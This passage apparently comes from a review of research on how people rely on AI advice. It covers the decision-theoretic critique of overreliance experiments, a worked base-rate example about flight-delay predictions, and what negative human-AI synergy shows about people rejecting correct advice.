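Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) argue in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* that many experiments cannot show that people decided badly. They say researchers can call a decision biased only if they gave participants enough information for a perfectly rational person to work out the best choice. This includes how the experimenters will score the decisions and what the AI's advice implies about the chance of each outcome. Of 39 studies that claimed to find flaws in people's decisions with AI, only 10 met this standard in at least one experimental group.

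Their main example is an imaginary experiment in which people decide whether to book flights. An AI predicts which flights will be late, and participants know it is right 80% of the time. People who see explanations follow wrong predictions more often. The researchers conclude that explanations cause overreliance, even though they haven't told participants how often flights are late.

Some invented numbers show why that matters. Suppose that the AI correctly classifies 80% of late flights and 80% of punctual ones.

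| Late flights per 100 | Warnings that are right | Warnings that are false | Chance that a warning is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 | 10 | 80% |
| 10 | 8 | 18 | 31% |

If half of all flights are late, it makes sense to believe the AI's warning that a flight will be late. If only one in ten is late, most warnings are false, and a person with no other information should ignore them. The AI is 80% accurate in both cases, so participants who know only its accuracy cannot tell whether to believe its warnings.

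The objection is strong against claims that people are irrational. It applies, for example, to the film experiments, where participants could not have known that the AI was almost always wrong about such questions. It applies less to Dietvorst's experiments, where many participants had seen the model outperform people before they bet against it.

This objection is much weaker against the pooled estimates. If a person and an AI together score below the AI alone, they have lost accuracy, whether or not the person could have known better. Similarly, if people randomly assigned to see an explanation accept more wrong advice than people who don't see one, the explanation caused the difference, even if accepting the advice was reasonable. Underreliance and overreliance, as defined at the start, describe what people did, not whether it was reasonable.

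The objection affects how well the estimates apply to real work. People in many jobs also lack good information about how often an AI is wrong, so an experiment that withholds it may be realistic. But participants in a short experiment may not know how common each outcome is, as experienced workers often do. Berger and colleagues therefore suspect that the research makes cooperation between people and AI look worse than it could be. Feedback can supply some of the missing information, but Hullman and colleagues note that people learn little from any single case and may need many.

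### What negative synergy says about the two failures

When the AI is more accurate than the person, the gap between the AI's accuracy and the pair's gives a minimum rate of underreliance, the rejection of correct advice. A person who accepts every suggestion scores as well as the AI, so the pair can score lower only if the person rejects correct advice. If the pair's accuracy is five percentage points below the AI's, the person must have rejected correct advice in at least 5% of cases.

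*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports that participants were right 49.8% of the time after seeing an AI's answers, although they had been told that the AI was right about 76% of the time. Their accuracy was almost the same with explanations, at 48.8%. If the AI really was 76% accurate on these questions, participants rejected at least a third of its right answers. People who had been more confident in their own answer were less likely to switch.

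The shortfall does not measure how much people over-rely on AI. In the next example, two people each judge 100 cases with two possible answers, using an AI that is right on 80 of them.

| | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice rejected | 15 | 6 |
| Wrong advice accepted | 10 | 19 |
| Right decisions | 75 | 75 |

Both are five points less accurate than the AI. The first makes most of their errors by rejecting correct advice, and the second by accepting wrong advice. They would look identical in a meta-analysis of accuracy, but they need different help.

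When people are better than the AI but do worse with its help than alone, this points to overreliance instead, because they must have given up more right answers than they gained from the AI. In the 2024 analysis, pairs with a better human did better on average than either partner alone. Some wrong advice still misled people in those experiments, but they gained more from the right advice than they lost.

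The average synergy of −0.54 when the AI alone outperformed the person alone is therefore good evidence that people in these experiments rejected correct advice, but not that they disliked algorithms. They may have been overconfident, or unaware of how accurate the AI was. The result also does not show that the AI should decide alone. Most of the experiments counted all errors equally, and Vaccaro and colleagues point out that a person who lowers average accuracy may still be worth including if they prevent a few very serious mistakes.
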